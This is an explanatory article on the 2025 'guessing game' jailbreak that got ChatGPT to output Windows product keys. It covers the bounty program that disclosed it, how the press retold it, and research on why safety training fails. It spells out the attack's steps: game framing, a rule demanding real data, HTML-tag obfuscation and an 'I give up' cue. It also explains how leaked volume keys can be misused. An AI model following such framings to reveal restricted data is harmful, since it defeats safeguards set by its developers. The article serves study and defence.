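# The "guessing game" jailbreak that got ChatGPT to reveal Windows product keys (July 2025)

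## What happened, and how was it reported?

In July 2025 the security researcher Marco Figueroa described a way to make ChatGPT, the American company OpenAI's chatbot, output product keys for Microsoft's Windows 10. The user posed the request as a guessing game, and when the game ended the chatbot supplied a key. Figueroa headed 0DIN, a program at Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser) that pays outsiders for reports of flaws in AI models. In *ChatGPT Guessing Game Leads To Users Extracting Free Windows OS Keys*, published on 0DIN's website on 8 July, Figueroa (2025) wrote that the trick had been submitted the year before. The press picked up the story the next day. It spread partly because Figueroa told the technology news site The Register that one of the keys belonged to the bank Wells Fargo.

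A product key is the 25-character code that a user enters to install or activate a copy of Windows. The jailbreak got keys from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and from a smaller version, GPT-4o mini. Both are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a large body of writing. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on material dating up to October 2023, including web crawls (bulk automated copies of web pages) and archives that it licensed from other companies. People post Windows keys on public forums, and a crawler that copies a forum also copies the keys.

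ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for such keys. A guardrail is any measure to stop a model from giving restricted output, whether its developers train the model to refuse or add a separate filter. Figueroa lists serial numbers among the things that guardrails protect, along with security-related data and other confidential details. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model gives what its developers trained it or set it up to refuse. The attacker types messages into the same box as every other user and doesn't need to break into a computer. In this case, the game and some disguising of the sensitive words were enough.

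### A bounty program for other companies' models

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws, which gives people who find them a reason to tell someone who will get them fixed. Mozilla traced the idea to Netscape in *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, the announcement that launched 0DIN. Netscape began paying for bugs in its web browser in the mid-1990s. In 2002, the security firm iDefense began buying reports about any vendor's software, and TippingPoint did the same from 2005 with its Zero Day Initiative. Later platforms such as HackerOne let companies take reports directly. Mozilla complained that the AI companies on those platforms either paid for defects in the software around their models but not in the models themselves, or ran model bounties only temporarily.

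0DIN, short for 0Day Investigative Network, returned to the iDefense arrangement, with Mozilla paying for flaws in other companies' models. (A "zero-day" is a flaw that the vendor has had no time to fix.) This is how Mozilla, a browser maker, came to publish a flaw in an OpenAI product. The Mozilla Corporation owns and operates 0DIN, according to the privacy notice that 0DIN (2025) published in the same month as the guessing-game post.

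Figueroa had described 0DIN's process for handling such submissions in Mozilla's *0Din* (2024). A participant who finds a flaw within the program's scope sends a detailed report, 0DIN's team verifies it and judges its impact, and the participant receives a reward that depends on severity. The program's categories included guardrail jailbreaks and "training data leakage", meaning the extraction of sensitive information from the data used to build a model. The guessing game could plausibly have fit either category. Figueroa's post treats it as a guardrail jailbreak, but reporters later took an interest in the possibility of leakage.

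0DIN's terms, last updated on 2 October 2026, are more detailed but may differ from those that applied in 2024. A researcher first sends an abstract, and within three business days 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay. The researcher then sends full details, which 0DIN tries to validate within two weeks, and must keep quiet during that time. Rewards run from $500 to $15,000. Guardrail jailbreaks start anywhere from low to high severity, which would put most of them at $5,000 or less. Once 0DIN and the researcher have a contract, 0DIN tries to reach the company that makes the model, which can opt to receive the full report.

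In *Research*, 0DIN describes two measures of how serious a jailbreak is. A severity score from 0 to 10 rises with the number of models the jailbreak works on and how easily it carries over to other topics. A "social impact score" measures the harm the output could do, and 0DIN bases the reward on harm rather than cleverness. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes the test topics behind the severity score, which cover illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Windows keys do not obviously fit any of these, except perhaps copyright violations. Figueroa's post gives neither score for the guessing game and mentions no bounty.

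0DIN can take a long time to publish a report. For a flaw in an application built on a model, it gives a vendor that responds up to 120 days before going public. For a flaw in a model, there is no deadline, and 0DIN publishes when it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer matters much for mainstream models. One 0DIN report on GPT-4o, which credits its finder by name, has a disclosure date of 3 July 2025 and a publication date of 18 August 2026, more than thirteen months later. At the latest count in 0DIN's *Public Disclosures*, 92 reports, about one in ten, were public and 796 were hidden. When 0DIN began releasing the public reports as a weekly dataset in May 2026, Thal (2026), in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, explained that most records hold only a summary, the affected model and the finder's name, while a small vetted group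 includes the actual prompts. Figueroa's post gave more detail than most of these records, including the entire prompt and a short script for generating it.

0DIN sells access to the hidden reports through a subscription feed. Customers get the prompts, the models' responses and rules for detecting each attack, and 0DIN advertises "hundreds of days of early access" to them. 0DIN is open about paying researchers to find out how AI breaks and turning the results into products. Figueroa (2025) announced the feed in *ODIN Product Launch* on 7 July 2025, along with a scanner that tests a customer's own models against the jailbreaks in the feed. The guessing-game post went up the next day, but the coverage did not mention the timing.

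The timing could be a coincidence, and the jailbreak is real either way. Still, a company that starts selling jailbreak intelligence on a Monday has a strong reason to want a memorable jailbreak, such as one that gets free Windows keys out of ChatGPT, in the news on Tuesday. This commercial interest matters most for the parts of the story that only Figueroa's account supports.

### From submission to headline

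Figueroa dated the submission only to "last year", meaning 2024. It was most likely in the second half of the year, since OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024. At least six months therefore passed between the report to 0DIN and the post of 8 July 2025, and Figueroa did not explain in the post what happened in between.

The Register published its article on 9 July, after speaking to Figueroa. The Wells Fargo key and a warning to organizations about API keys, which both appear in later coverage, come from that conversation. API keys are secret codes that let one program use another's services, and the warning was that a key uploaded by mistake to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, can end up in a model's training data. *Clever Jailbreak Makes ChatGPT Give Away Pirated Windows Activation Keys*, Tangermann's article for the science and technology site Futurism, quoted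 the warning and credited The Register.

Other technology sites then reported the story, and TechSpot added a test of its own. TechRadar's *Researcher tricks ChatGPT into revealing security keys* and Windows Central's *ChatGPT falls for another Windows license key scam* reported much the same information, while Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can be fooled into revealing valid Windows serial keys* relied only on the 0DIN post. By the evening of 10 July, the security site Red Hot Cyber had covered the story in *Need a Microsoft Windows product key?* (2025). The Ukrainian site dev.ua based its version on TechSpot's. TechSpot had taken the Wells Fargo remark from The Register, which got it from Figueroa.

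With that many hands, details shifted. The table sets the main retellings beside the original post.

| Account | Who found the jailbreak | Which model | The Wells Fargo key | New reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figueroa | Unnamed "researchers", then "the researcher" | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Absent | The original account |
| TechSpot | "One person" | GPT-4o | Credited to Figueroa, through The Register | Tried the prompt |
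| TechRadar | "Other researchers" | GPT-4 | Credited to Figueroa, with no mention of The Register | None |
| Windows Central | Figueroa | "ChatGPT-4" | Stated as fact | None on this case |
| Tangermann | An unnamed researcher | No version given | Absent | None |
| Notebookcheck | "An AI bug hunter" | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Absent | None |

Who found the jailbreak remains unknown. Figueroa's post describes it throughout as somebody else's work, submitted to 0DIN's bounty program. Tangermann and TechRadar read the post correctly, but Windows Central presented the jailbreak as a new method that Figueroa himself had used, and dev.ua also reported that Figueroa had talked the chatbot into revealing the keys. 0DIN's current terms bar Mozilla employees from the bounty, so if a similar rule held in 2024, Figueroa, as head of the program, could not have made the submission. The finder may simply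 have chosen to stay anonymous, which 0DIN allows. Figueroa refers to one researcher in some places and several in others.

Some reports also got the model's name wrong. The last character of "GPT-4o" is the letter o, for "omni", but it is easy to misread as a zero, and Red Hot Cyber wrote "ChatGPT 4.0". TechRadar dropped the letter and wrote "GPT-4", which is a different model that OpenAI had released more than a year before GPT-4o. Anyone who relied on these names to repeat the experiment, or to work out which training data the keys might have come from, would have started with the wrong model.

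The Wells Fargo key matters more, because it turned a story about pirated software into one about a bank's secrets. The 0DIN post doesn't mention it. Figueroa wrote there that the keys were a mix of Home, Pro and Enterprise keys, not unique, and common on public forums, which is hard to reconcile with one of them being a bank's private key. The only source for the claim in any of this coverage is the remark to The Register by Figueroa, who had a product to launch. TechSpot stated the claim as fact in its opening paragraph and gave the source only later. Windows Central credited The Register for the overall story but stated this detail as fact, one sentence after telling readers that the codes had already circulated on social media and forums. TechRadar credited Figueroa's account of the jailbreak but not The Register, and changed the claim to "at least one key". A reader who saw three or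 four of these articles could easily have taken each as a separate confirmation, although they all relied on the same remark.

Most of the coverage was paraphrase, with very little new reporting. The Register spoke to Figueroa. TechSpot entered the published prompt into ChatGPT, received a refusal, and inferred that OpenAI had since blocked the jailbreak. That refusal is the only sign in the coverage that anything had changed. Windows Central added background from its own report a week earlier about users who coaxed Windows 7 keys out of ChatGPT with a story about a dead grandmother. Many of those users had found the keys useless. Tangermann pointed out that the affair was awkward for Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest financial backer.

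None of the retellings in the table includes a comment from OpenAI, Microsoft or Wells Fargo, and no statement on the case by OpenAI or Wells Fargo has turned up elsewhere. OpenAI does sometimes respond to such reports. In January 2025, Cullen (2025) published a notice about a different ChatGPT jailbreak in the vulnerability database of the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for security flaws. The notice includes a short statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked the finder and promised continued work against jailbreaks. It also gives the date OpenAI learned of the problem, 16 December 2024. Figueroa's post gives no such date for the guessing game, so it is unclear whether OpenAI heard about the trick from 0DIN in 2024 or read about it in July 2025.

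## Why did the game get past ChatGPT's safeguards?

The user asked ChatGPT to think of a string of characters and answer yes-or-no questions about it until the user gave up. The string had to be a genuine Windows 10 serial number. ChatGPT revealed the first few characters of a key when the user asked for a hint, and the rest when the user gave up. TechSpot also mentions a wrong guess just before the end.

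### The four parts of the trick

The game was meant to make the request look harmless, and it also spread the request over several messages. ChatGPT only had to agree to play in its first reply, so that reply contained nothing for a guardrail to block.

The game's rules required ChatGPT to play and to use real data. Without the rule about real data, ChatGPT could have followed the user's instructions and still ended the game with an invented string that was useless for installing Windows. The rule made a real key more likely but couldn't guarantee one, since a language model on its own can't check a key with Microsoft.

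Figueroa considered "I give up" the most critical step, because the game's rules required the model to reveal the string as soon as the user typed those words. The phrase is harmless on its own, so a filter that checked only the newest message would not flag it.

Only the phrase naming the Windows serial number gave the request away, so the finder broke it up with tags from HTML, the code behind web pages. This technique, called obfuscation, disguises words so that a safeguard misses them but the model still understands them. GPT-4o could presumably read the phrase despite the tags because it was trained on web pages.

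### How well does Figueroa's explanation hold up?

Figueroa thought that the playful framing hid the user's purpose, that the rules created a sense of obligation, and that the guardrails relied on keywords and so missed the disguised phrase. The keys were also common on public forums, which Figueroa suggested may have led the model to misjudge their sensitivity. These explanations are plausible, but the post has little evidence to show which of them mattered. Figueroa gave no success rate and described no trial with any part removed, so either the game or the tags that disguised the phrase might have been enough alone.

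Figueroa's explanation doesn't quite match the prompt either. It refers to a rule that the AI "cannot lie", which TechSpot repeated, but the printed prompt has no such rule and only forbids fictional data. Figueroa's published script for generating similar prompts also leaves out the "I give up" cue, which is odd if that was the most critical step. Perhaps the finder used several versions and the post mixed them together.

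Figueroa noted in the post that the guardrails occasionally blocked the attempt, and that restarting the conversation or rewording the message could often get around this. That counts against the simplest form of the keyword explanation, because a filter that searches messages for forbidden words should give the same result for the same message every time. If a restart alone was sometimes enough, the most likely cause of the blocks is the model's own trained tendency to refuse. ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. A filter on ChatGPT's replies would also give varying results, since the replies vary.

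Windows Central attributed the keyword-matching to how AI models are trained, while TechRadar described it as a gap in the guardrails. Figueroa was working outside OpenAI and could not directly examine the training or the guardrails.

An older trick suggests that framing can work without disguising the request. HotHardware's *Here's How To Use ChatGPT To Generate Functional Windows 11 Install Keys* describes a user who got Windows 10 Pro keys by asking for them in plain words, with ChatGPT playing a dead grandmother who read them out at bedtime. OpenAI may have made this harder by the time of the guessing game, which could have made the tags necessary. But the Windows 7 keys in Windows Central's earlier report came from much the same story.

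### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), published two years before Figueroa's post, explains such tricks more carefully than the post does. It traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposes two reasons that safety training fails, the first of which is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can set them against each other, so that refusing means disobeying an instruction or writing an unlikely continuation of the text. The guessing game fits this description. ChatGPT had agreed to play, and the rules dictated what came after the cue. In ordinary writing, when a player gives up, the other player normally tells them the answer.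 Refusing at that point would go against both the instructions and this usual pattern.

The other weakness is "mismatched generalization". A model learns language from a much wider range of text than its developers use for safety training, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read harmful requests in Base64 and sometimes answered them, while the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. The HTML tags probably worked similarly, though they disguise the text much less than Base64 does.

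Wei and colleagues also made a comparison that Figueroa's post lacks, testing 30 methods on 32 harmful requests. Two attacks based on competing objectives got GPT-4 to answer 22% and 25% of the requests. When the researchers replaced the crucial wording with something neutral or opposite, the rates fell to 6% and zero. The Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests alone and 56% when combined with the other two. A combination with further tricks reached 94%. The guessing game also combines methods, with rules that press for an answer and a disguise for the sensitive phrase, so its parts may well have achieved more together than any of them would have alone.

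The fit is still an inference. Wei and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internal workings and called their confirmation indirect. Later researchers have used open models, which anyone can inspect, to study what happens inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal signal for "this is harmful" is distinct from its signal for "refuse". A model can therefore register a request as harmful and answer it anyway. This newer evidence points to a different explanation from Figueroa's, which was roughly that the framing may fool the model about what the user wants.

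Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found this pattern in role-play, a close relative of the guessing game. They gave four open models harmful requests, first plainly and then inside role-play scenarios. The models refused between 41% and 99% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the test set, but at most about 10% of the same requests in role-play. (Except with one model, the role-play versions also dropped a standard opening instruction, so role-play may not account for the whole fall.)

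To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how differently the model represented the two. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong under role-play as without it, and 0 means it has vanished. When role-play overcame a refusal, three of the models kept most of the difference at the words of the request (0.75 to 0.80) but had lost most of it by the point where the answer begins (0.09 to 0.14).

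Chowdhury and colleagues then tested the parts of the role-play separately and together. Adding a scenario to a set of closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Assigning the model a character when both were already present added only 12. Some parts had little effect alone but a much larger effect in combination. If the guessing game works the same way, it may be a mistake to look for a single most critical step.

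*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found something close to competing objectives inside the models it studied. It identified some attention heads, the small components that carry information between words in a model, that promote refusal and others that promote continuing the text. In an older Llama model, a jailbreak succeeded on 16% of the requests in one test set. Amplifying three of the refusal heads cut this to about 4%, and amplifying three of the continuation heads raised it to 64%. The jailbreak was not a game, and neither team could examine GPT-4o.

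There is also evidence that framing can matter more than subject. *DeflectBench* (2026) measured how often four models refused to write fallacious arguments. The average refusal rate varied only between 19% and 30% across 80 claims, but refusals nearly disappeared in all four models when the user asked under a coaching frame. Writing a fallacious argument and revealing a Windows key are both mild harms, so this is a fairer comparison than the requests for criminal advice in most jailbreak research.

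### ChatGPT had no key in mind

An ordinary chat model can't pick a key at the start of a game and keep it hidden until the end, though Figueroa's statement that giving up made the AI reveal "previously hidden information" suggests that ChatGPT did. The model answers each message from the text of the conversation and has no private notes from earlier turns. Some newer models write hidden reasoning before they answer, but standard chat interfaces discard it between turns.

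*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves this. Suppose that two secret words both fit the conversation so far, and that the player's next question has a different correct answer for each. The probability of each possible reply depends only on the conversation and the new question, so it is the same whichever word is supposed to be the secret. The model will therefore sometimes answer incorrectly for at least one of the two words.

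The researchers also tested it. After four turns of Hangman, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues. Four models working only from the visible conversation gave consistent answers in 2% to 12% of games. When the same models could keep their hidden reasoning, the figure rose to between 82% and 98%.

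Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in experiments closer to the jailbreak. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether it was one particular number. They asked about each number 200 times, in a new conversation each time. If a model really picks a number and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1. For GPT-4o mini and two of the three GPT-4o versions, the total was 0 because they always said no.

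A strong preference for one number can give a model a total near 1, the same result as keeping a number secret. The third version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored 1.085, but when the researchers changed the range, the total rose to 2.18 for three numbers and fell to 0.08 for twenty. This version also strongly favored seven. With the randomness of its answers turned almost all the way down, it answered yes to seven about 90% of the time, and the total was 0.985.

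In a second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games and GPT-4o in 173. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of GPT-4o's mistakes had nothing to do with forgetting a secret. When Huang and colleagues told it the object and supplied the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5% of games without a contradiction.

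ChatGPT therefore generated the key as it wrote it out, using what it had learned in training, rather than revealing one it had picked earlier and kept hidden. It may have favored a particular key, as GPT-4o favored a particular number, but any yes-or-no answers it gave during the game weren't based on a key it had already chosen. The hint probably mattered more than Figueroa's account suggests, because once the first few characters were in the conversation, the model could continue from them, and text prediction is well suited to completing a partial key.

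### Did OpenAI fix it?

Figueroa recommended that developers prepare for obfuscation, build "logic-level safeguards" that detect deceptive framing, and look for keywords as well as patterns of social engineering (manipulating someone into giving up information). These are sensible aims, but Figueroa did not explain how to build these safeguards.

ChatGPT refused when TechSpot tried the prompt, but this is weak evidence that the flaw had been fixed. ChatGPT declined to share real serial numbers "whether in a game or not", so it had recognized both the game and the disguised phrase. But Figueroa had already written that the guardrails sometimes blocked the approach, and TechSpot did not mention repeating the attempt, so the refusal could have been luck.

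Even if ChatGPT reliably refused that prompt, other framings could still work. Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude v1.3 model refused every role-play attack they tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack worked. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that safety training on some types of prompt did not carry over reliably to others.

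OpenAI described the underlying problem in August 2025, a month after Figueroa's post. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper by its researchers (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), says that the models in ChatGPT had traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent, and that this could be brittle when a prompt obscures that intent. The guessing game was meant to obscure the user's intent in this way.

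With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an alternative that trains the model to judge whether its answer would be safe. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The model can't tell whether the person is planning a holiday display or a bomb, but it can limit what it reveals. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that the new model was safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and that its remaining failures were less severe.

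A separate filter on ChatGPT's replies would suit product keys rather well, because a usable key has 25 characters in a recognizable format, however the user words the request. The filter could look for that format without having to understand the game, although a user might then ask ChatGPT to disguise the key too.

Other researchers are trying to repair the link between recognizing harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the two signals together in both the prompt and the response. It is hard to do this without making the model refuse everything. Chowdhury and colleagues brought back refusals by editing a model's internal state just before it answered, but one such edit also raised refusals of harmless requests by 87 percentage points in Google's Gemma model.

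OpenAI's models have changed a good deal since GPT-4o. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and a program of internal and external jailbreak testing. This makes the old guessing game less likely to still work, and it is better evidence of progress than TechSpot's single refusal.

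## What were the keys worth, and did one belong to Wells Fargo?

A genuine Windows key may not save anyone the price of a license, because installing Windows and activating it are separate steps. During installation, the key mainly determines which edition of Windows is installed. Microsoft's *Plan for volume activation* explains that, to activate Windows afterwards, the computer sends Microsoft the product key, the Windows version and some information about the device. Microsoft then checks that the key is valid and hasn't been revoked, and links it to that installation.

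People can largely use Windows 10 as normal without activating it, apart from a watermark in the corner of the screen and occasional reminders, according to gHacks' *Do you really need a product key to use Windows 10?*. Ed Tittel, in *Using Windows 10 Generic Keys*, adds that some features and personalization settings stop working after 30 days, and that the user is then breaking the license terms. So only a key that activates Windows is worth anything close to the price of a license. Tangermann put the official price of Windows 10 at more than $40, though Anonymous (2022), in *What happens if i dont activate windows*, complained on Microsoft's forum about having to pay $200 for the Pro edition.

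### What a stranger could do with each kind of key

A retail key comes with a single purchased copy of Windows. Microsoft's *Get help with Windows activation errors* says that each product key is unique to one user and one device, and that a key becomes invalid if people use it, or try to use it, on several devices. A stranger who obtained an unused retail key could activate one computer and leave the buyer with a key that no longer works. A retail key copied from a public forum is probably already invalid, since other readers will have tried it.

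Organizations with many computers can buy volume licenses instead, and one way to activate them is with a Multiple Activation Key (MAK). This confidential key permanently activates a set number of computers. Microsoft usually allows more activations than the organization has licenses, to leave room for reinstalling. A stranger with a MAK could activate computers until the allowance ran out, and the organization would then have to ask Microsoft for more activations.

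Larger organizations often run their own activation server, using Microsoft's Key Management Service (KMS). The server activates with Microsoft using a confidential KMS host key, and then activates the organization's computers. It starts activating ordinary Windows computers once at least 25 have requested activation. One host key can set up six servers, each of which can activate an unlimited number of computers. That makes a host key the most valuable kind to steal, because a stranger could use it to run a private activation server, at least until Microsoft blocked the key. Microsoft's *Volume Activation 2.0 Frequently Asked Questions* tells customers not to disclose their keys to outsiders or leave an activation server open to the internet.

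Each computer that activates through such a server still needs a key, but every computer running the same volume edition of Windows can use the same one. Microsoft publishes these generic keys on its website and calls them the only product keys that customers don't need to keep confidential. A generic key can't activate Windows unless the computer can reach an organization's activation system, so someone without that access can use the key to install Windows but not to activate it.

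Microsoft's published list has no key for Windows 10 Home, which it doesn't sell under volume agreements. But the online tutorial *Generic Product Keys to Install or Upgrade Windows 11 Editions* lists generic keys, in retail and volume versions, for every edition of Windows 10 and 11, including Home. These keys, also called "default keys", likewise install Windows without activating it. According to Winhelponline, PCs that upgraded to Windows 10 for free from Windows 7 or 8 automatically received a generic key, so many computers have the same one.

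### What did "valid" mean?

Figueroa wrote that the key from the guessing game "turned out to be valid", but did not describe a test. "Valid" could mean that the key had the right form (five groups of five characters), that Windows accepted it, or that it activated Windows.

| What ChatGPT might have produced | Right form | Accepted by Windows | Activates Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented characters in the right pattern | Yes | Almost certainly not | No |
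| A generic key | Yes | Yes | Only through an organization's activation system |
| A retail key or MAK with no activations left | Yes | Usually | No |
| A retail key or MAK with activations left | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft uses "valid" in two ways. In its instructions for the Windows licensing tool, it calls a key valid if Windows will install it, and activation is a separate command. On its support page, it calls a key not valid once people have used it on too many devices, even though the key itself hasn't changed. Dell's *Windows Server*, a troubleshooting guide, warns that Windows can accept a key and still fail to activate with it.

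The press mostly took "valid" in its strongest sense. Notebookcheck called the keys "active", Tangermann wrote that they could activate Windows, and TechRadar reported that the researchers had obtained a key to authenticate Windows for free. None of them mentioned anyone trying to activate a computer. There may have been a good reason not to try, since activating Windows with somebody else's key would be unlicensed use. But "Windows accepted the key" or "the key appears on Microsoft's website" would have been easy to write and much more informative than "valid".

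### The dead grandmother's keys

The dead-grandmother trick had already caused the same confusion in 2023. A Twitter user named Sid used it to get Windows 10 Pro keys, and the tweet showing them drew more than 12 million views. Earlier that year, a YouTuber had got ChatGPT to generate keys for Windows 95, and TechSpot reported that most people had not expected this to work for modern versions. Infopackets' *Dead Grandparents Overcome AI Content Filters* noted that some reports even implied ChatGPT was working out keys like a safecracker.

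Laptop Mag's *Is ChatGPT is handing out free Windows license keys?* said the keys were generic, and that most if not all of them were on Microsoft's website. They would install Windows but not activate it. Some people insisted that ChatGPT had given them full licenses, but Laptop Mag was skeptical. Infopackets was a little more cautious, saying only that most of the keys gave limited access.

Unactivated copies of Windows probably do get security updates, although Laptop Mag warned that they don't. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum said their unactivated virtual machines received the same updates as activated computers.

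Sid posted the keys he got with the grandmother prompt in 2023, so Laptop Mag could check them against Microsoft's list. In 2025, Figueroa redacted the key in the published screenshot on ethical grounds. This was sensible if there was any chance that the key belonged to somebody, but it meant that nobody outside 0DIN could check the key from the guessing game.

### Did one of the keys belong to Wells Fargo?

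Figueroa's description of the keys as common and not unique suggests that they were generic too. The post also calls them "temporary", which is not a type in Microsoft's guide but loosely fits a generic key, which Laptop Mag likened to a limited trial of Windows. The Register called the keys in the screenshots default keys. Tech2Geek, a weaker source with no apparent reporting of its own, specified a default key for Windows 10 Home. The mix of Home, Pro and Enterprise keys also fits, because public lists of generic keys cover all three.

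The remark to The Register suggests otherwise. TechSpot reported Figueroa as saying that one key was a private one owned by Wells Fargo. If so, it was most likely a MAK or a KMS host key, because those are the confidential keys that Microsoft issues to organizations.

The remark and the post could both be right. Someone with access to a real Wells Fargo key might have leaked it years earlier, and people then copied it between forums until it became "common". A bank of that size very probably has volume keys that could leak. But by 2025 a widely shared key might have been of little use, because strangers would have used up the activations on a MAK, and Microsoft can revoke any key it knows has leaked.

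Alternatively, the key may have been generic and somebody mistook it for the bank's. Volume editions of Windows come with a generic key installed, so a Wells Fargo laptop could easily have the same key as a laptop from any other company that activates through its own server. Someone could have copied the key from the bank's laptop and posted it as "the Wells Fargo key" in good faith. Winhelponline describes a similar mix-up that can happen on home PCs that had the free upgrade to Windows 10, where programs that look up the product key show only the generic key, not the one from the owner's earlier copy of Windows.

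Another possibility is that Figueroa relied on a label. People post lists of keys online, and a list might have had the bank's name beside one of them. That label could be correct, mistaken or a joke. ChatGPT might also have supplied the name itself, and chatbots do make up details like this.

An outsider could not find out who owns a key just by installing it. The license display that Dell describes shows the type of key, its last five characters and whether Windows is activated, but not the owner. It would, however, have shown whether the supposed Wells Fargo key was a MAK or a generic key, and Figueroa could have published that without revealing any of the key's characters.

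A leaked document would be better evidence. Microsoft lets volume customers download their keys as a file with an "Organization" column. If an employee had uploaded such a file to a public site by mistake, anyone who found it would see the owner's name on the same line as the key. The coverage doesn't mention such a file. Figueroa did warn about secrets uploaded to GitHub, but his warning concerned API keys. Without a leaked file, an outsider would have to ask Microsoft or Wells Fargo who owned the key.

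The evidence suggests that the keys were generic, but it can't rule out one exception. Figueroa may have had good but unpublished reasons for naming Wells Fargo. Still, a mistaken or unchecked label seems at least as likely as a real bank key, and Windows Central and others repeated the claim with more confidence than it deserves. Whichever explanation is right, the key was probably public before ChatGPT wrote it out.

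### What a leaked company key can do

The most famous leak of a company key involved Windows XP, released in 2001, and shows how serious such a leak can be. XP's activation system generated an ID from the computer's hardware and sent it to Microsoft along with the product key. Companies with thousands of PCs couldn't reasonably activate each one by hand, so Microsoft gave them volume keys that skipped the process, according to Windows Latest (2026). A piracy group leaked one of these keys five weeks before XP went on sale. Former Microsoft developer Dave Plummer said, in an account reported by Tom's Hardware, that XP's activation system had the key on its list of approved ones, so a computer using it never needed to contact Microsoft.

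The group also released a copy of the installation disc, so people had everything they needed to install XP without paying. According to Xataka On, Microsoft blocked the key in August 2004 with a major update, Service Pack 2. By then XP had been on sale for almost three years.

A leaked key would do less damage today. Microsoft introduced MAKs and KMS host keys with Windows Vista, XP's successor, according to its *How to Choose the Right Volume License Key for Windows*. A MAK still requires activation and allows only a limited number of activations. A host key is closer to the old XP key because it can activate any number of computers. But whoever steals it has to run a server, and the computers have to reconnect to that server at least every 180 days.

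If ChatGPT did give out a working Wells Fargo key, the bank could have lost some activations and might have needed a replacement key from Microsoft. A product key doesn't give access to a computer, a network or a bank account, so the leak would not have directly endangered the bank's customers.

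## Does the case show that ChatGPT had memorized secrets?

Figueroa told Jessica Lyons of The Register that the jailbreak worked partly because the model had learned the Windows keys in training. Tangermann thought this was "almost certainly" what had happened. They may well be right, but any key the model learned from Microsoft's own website wasn't a secret.

A model has memorized a sequence from its training data when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store the sequence so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorized sequence. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) warns against comparing memorization to a student learning for an exam. The weights hold statistical relationships rather than a list of texts, and for a memorized text these relationships are strong enough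 that the model can often write it out again.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model writes a product key one character at a time. If it gives each correct next character a probability of 99%, it will get all 25 characters right in about 78% of attempts. If it has learned nothing about the key and picks evenly among 24 characters, its chance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵.

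### Why the number of copies matters

Training adjusts the weights slightly each time a text appears, so repetition strengthens the same prediction. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured this by further training Gemma 2, a small Google model, on 50 email addresses and phone numbers. The researchers could extract none of them when each appeared once, 36% after five appearances, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. The number of repetitions needed varied a lot between models. In a wider test, the researchers extracted 64% of the secrets from one of Meta's Llama models after ten repetitions, but almost none from Gemma 3.

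That was brief extra training on a small dataset. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, studied seven open models whose original training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the data, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. The recovery rate barely changed up to 13 appearances and then rose steeply. Some of the matches may have been good guesses, since many Enron addresses follow a pattern based on the person's name. Windows 10 keys have no comparable pattern to guess from.

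The widely published generic keys are therefore easy for a model to memorize. Developers often remove duplicate documents before training, but this would still leave repeated copies of a key that appears on many different pages.

A secret posted only once is much harder for a model to memorize. *Position* (2025) argues that privacy research focuses too much on memorization and that the danger is overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times in training. The recovery rate for the Enron addresses, about 1 in 600, mostly supports this. But Makhlouf and colleagues also recovered 8 of the 564 phone numbers that appeared once (1.4%), so a single appearance doesn't make a secret safe.

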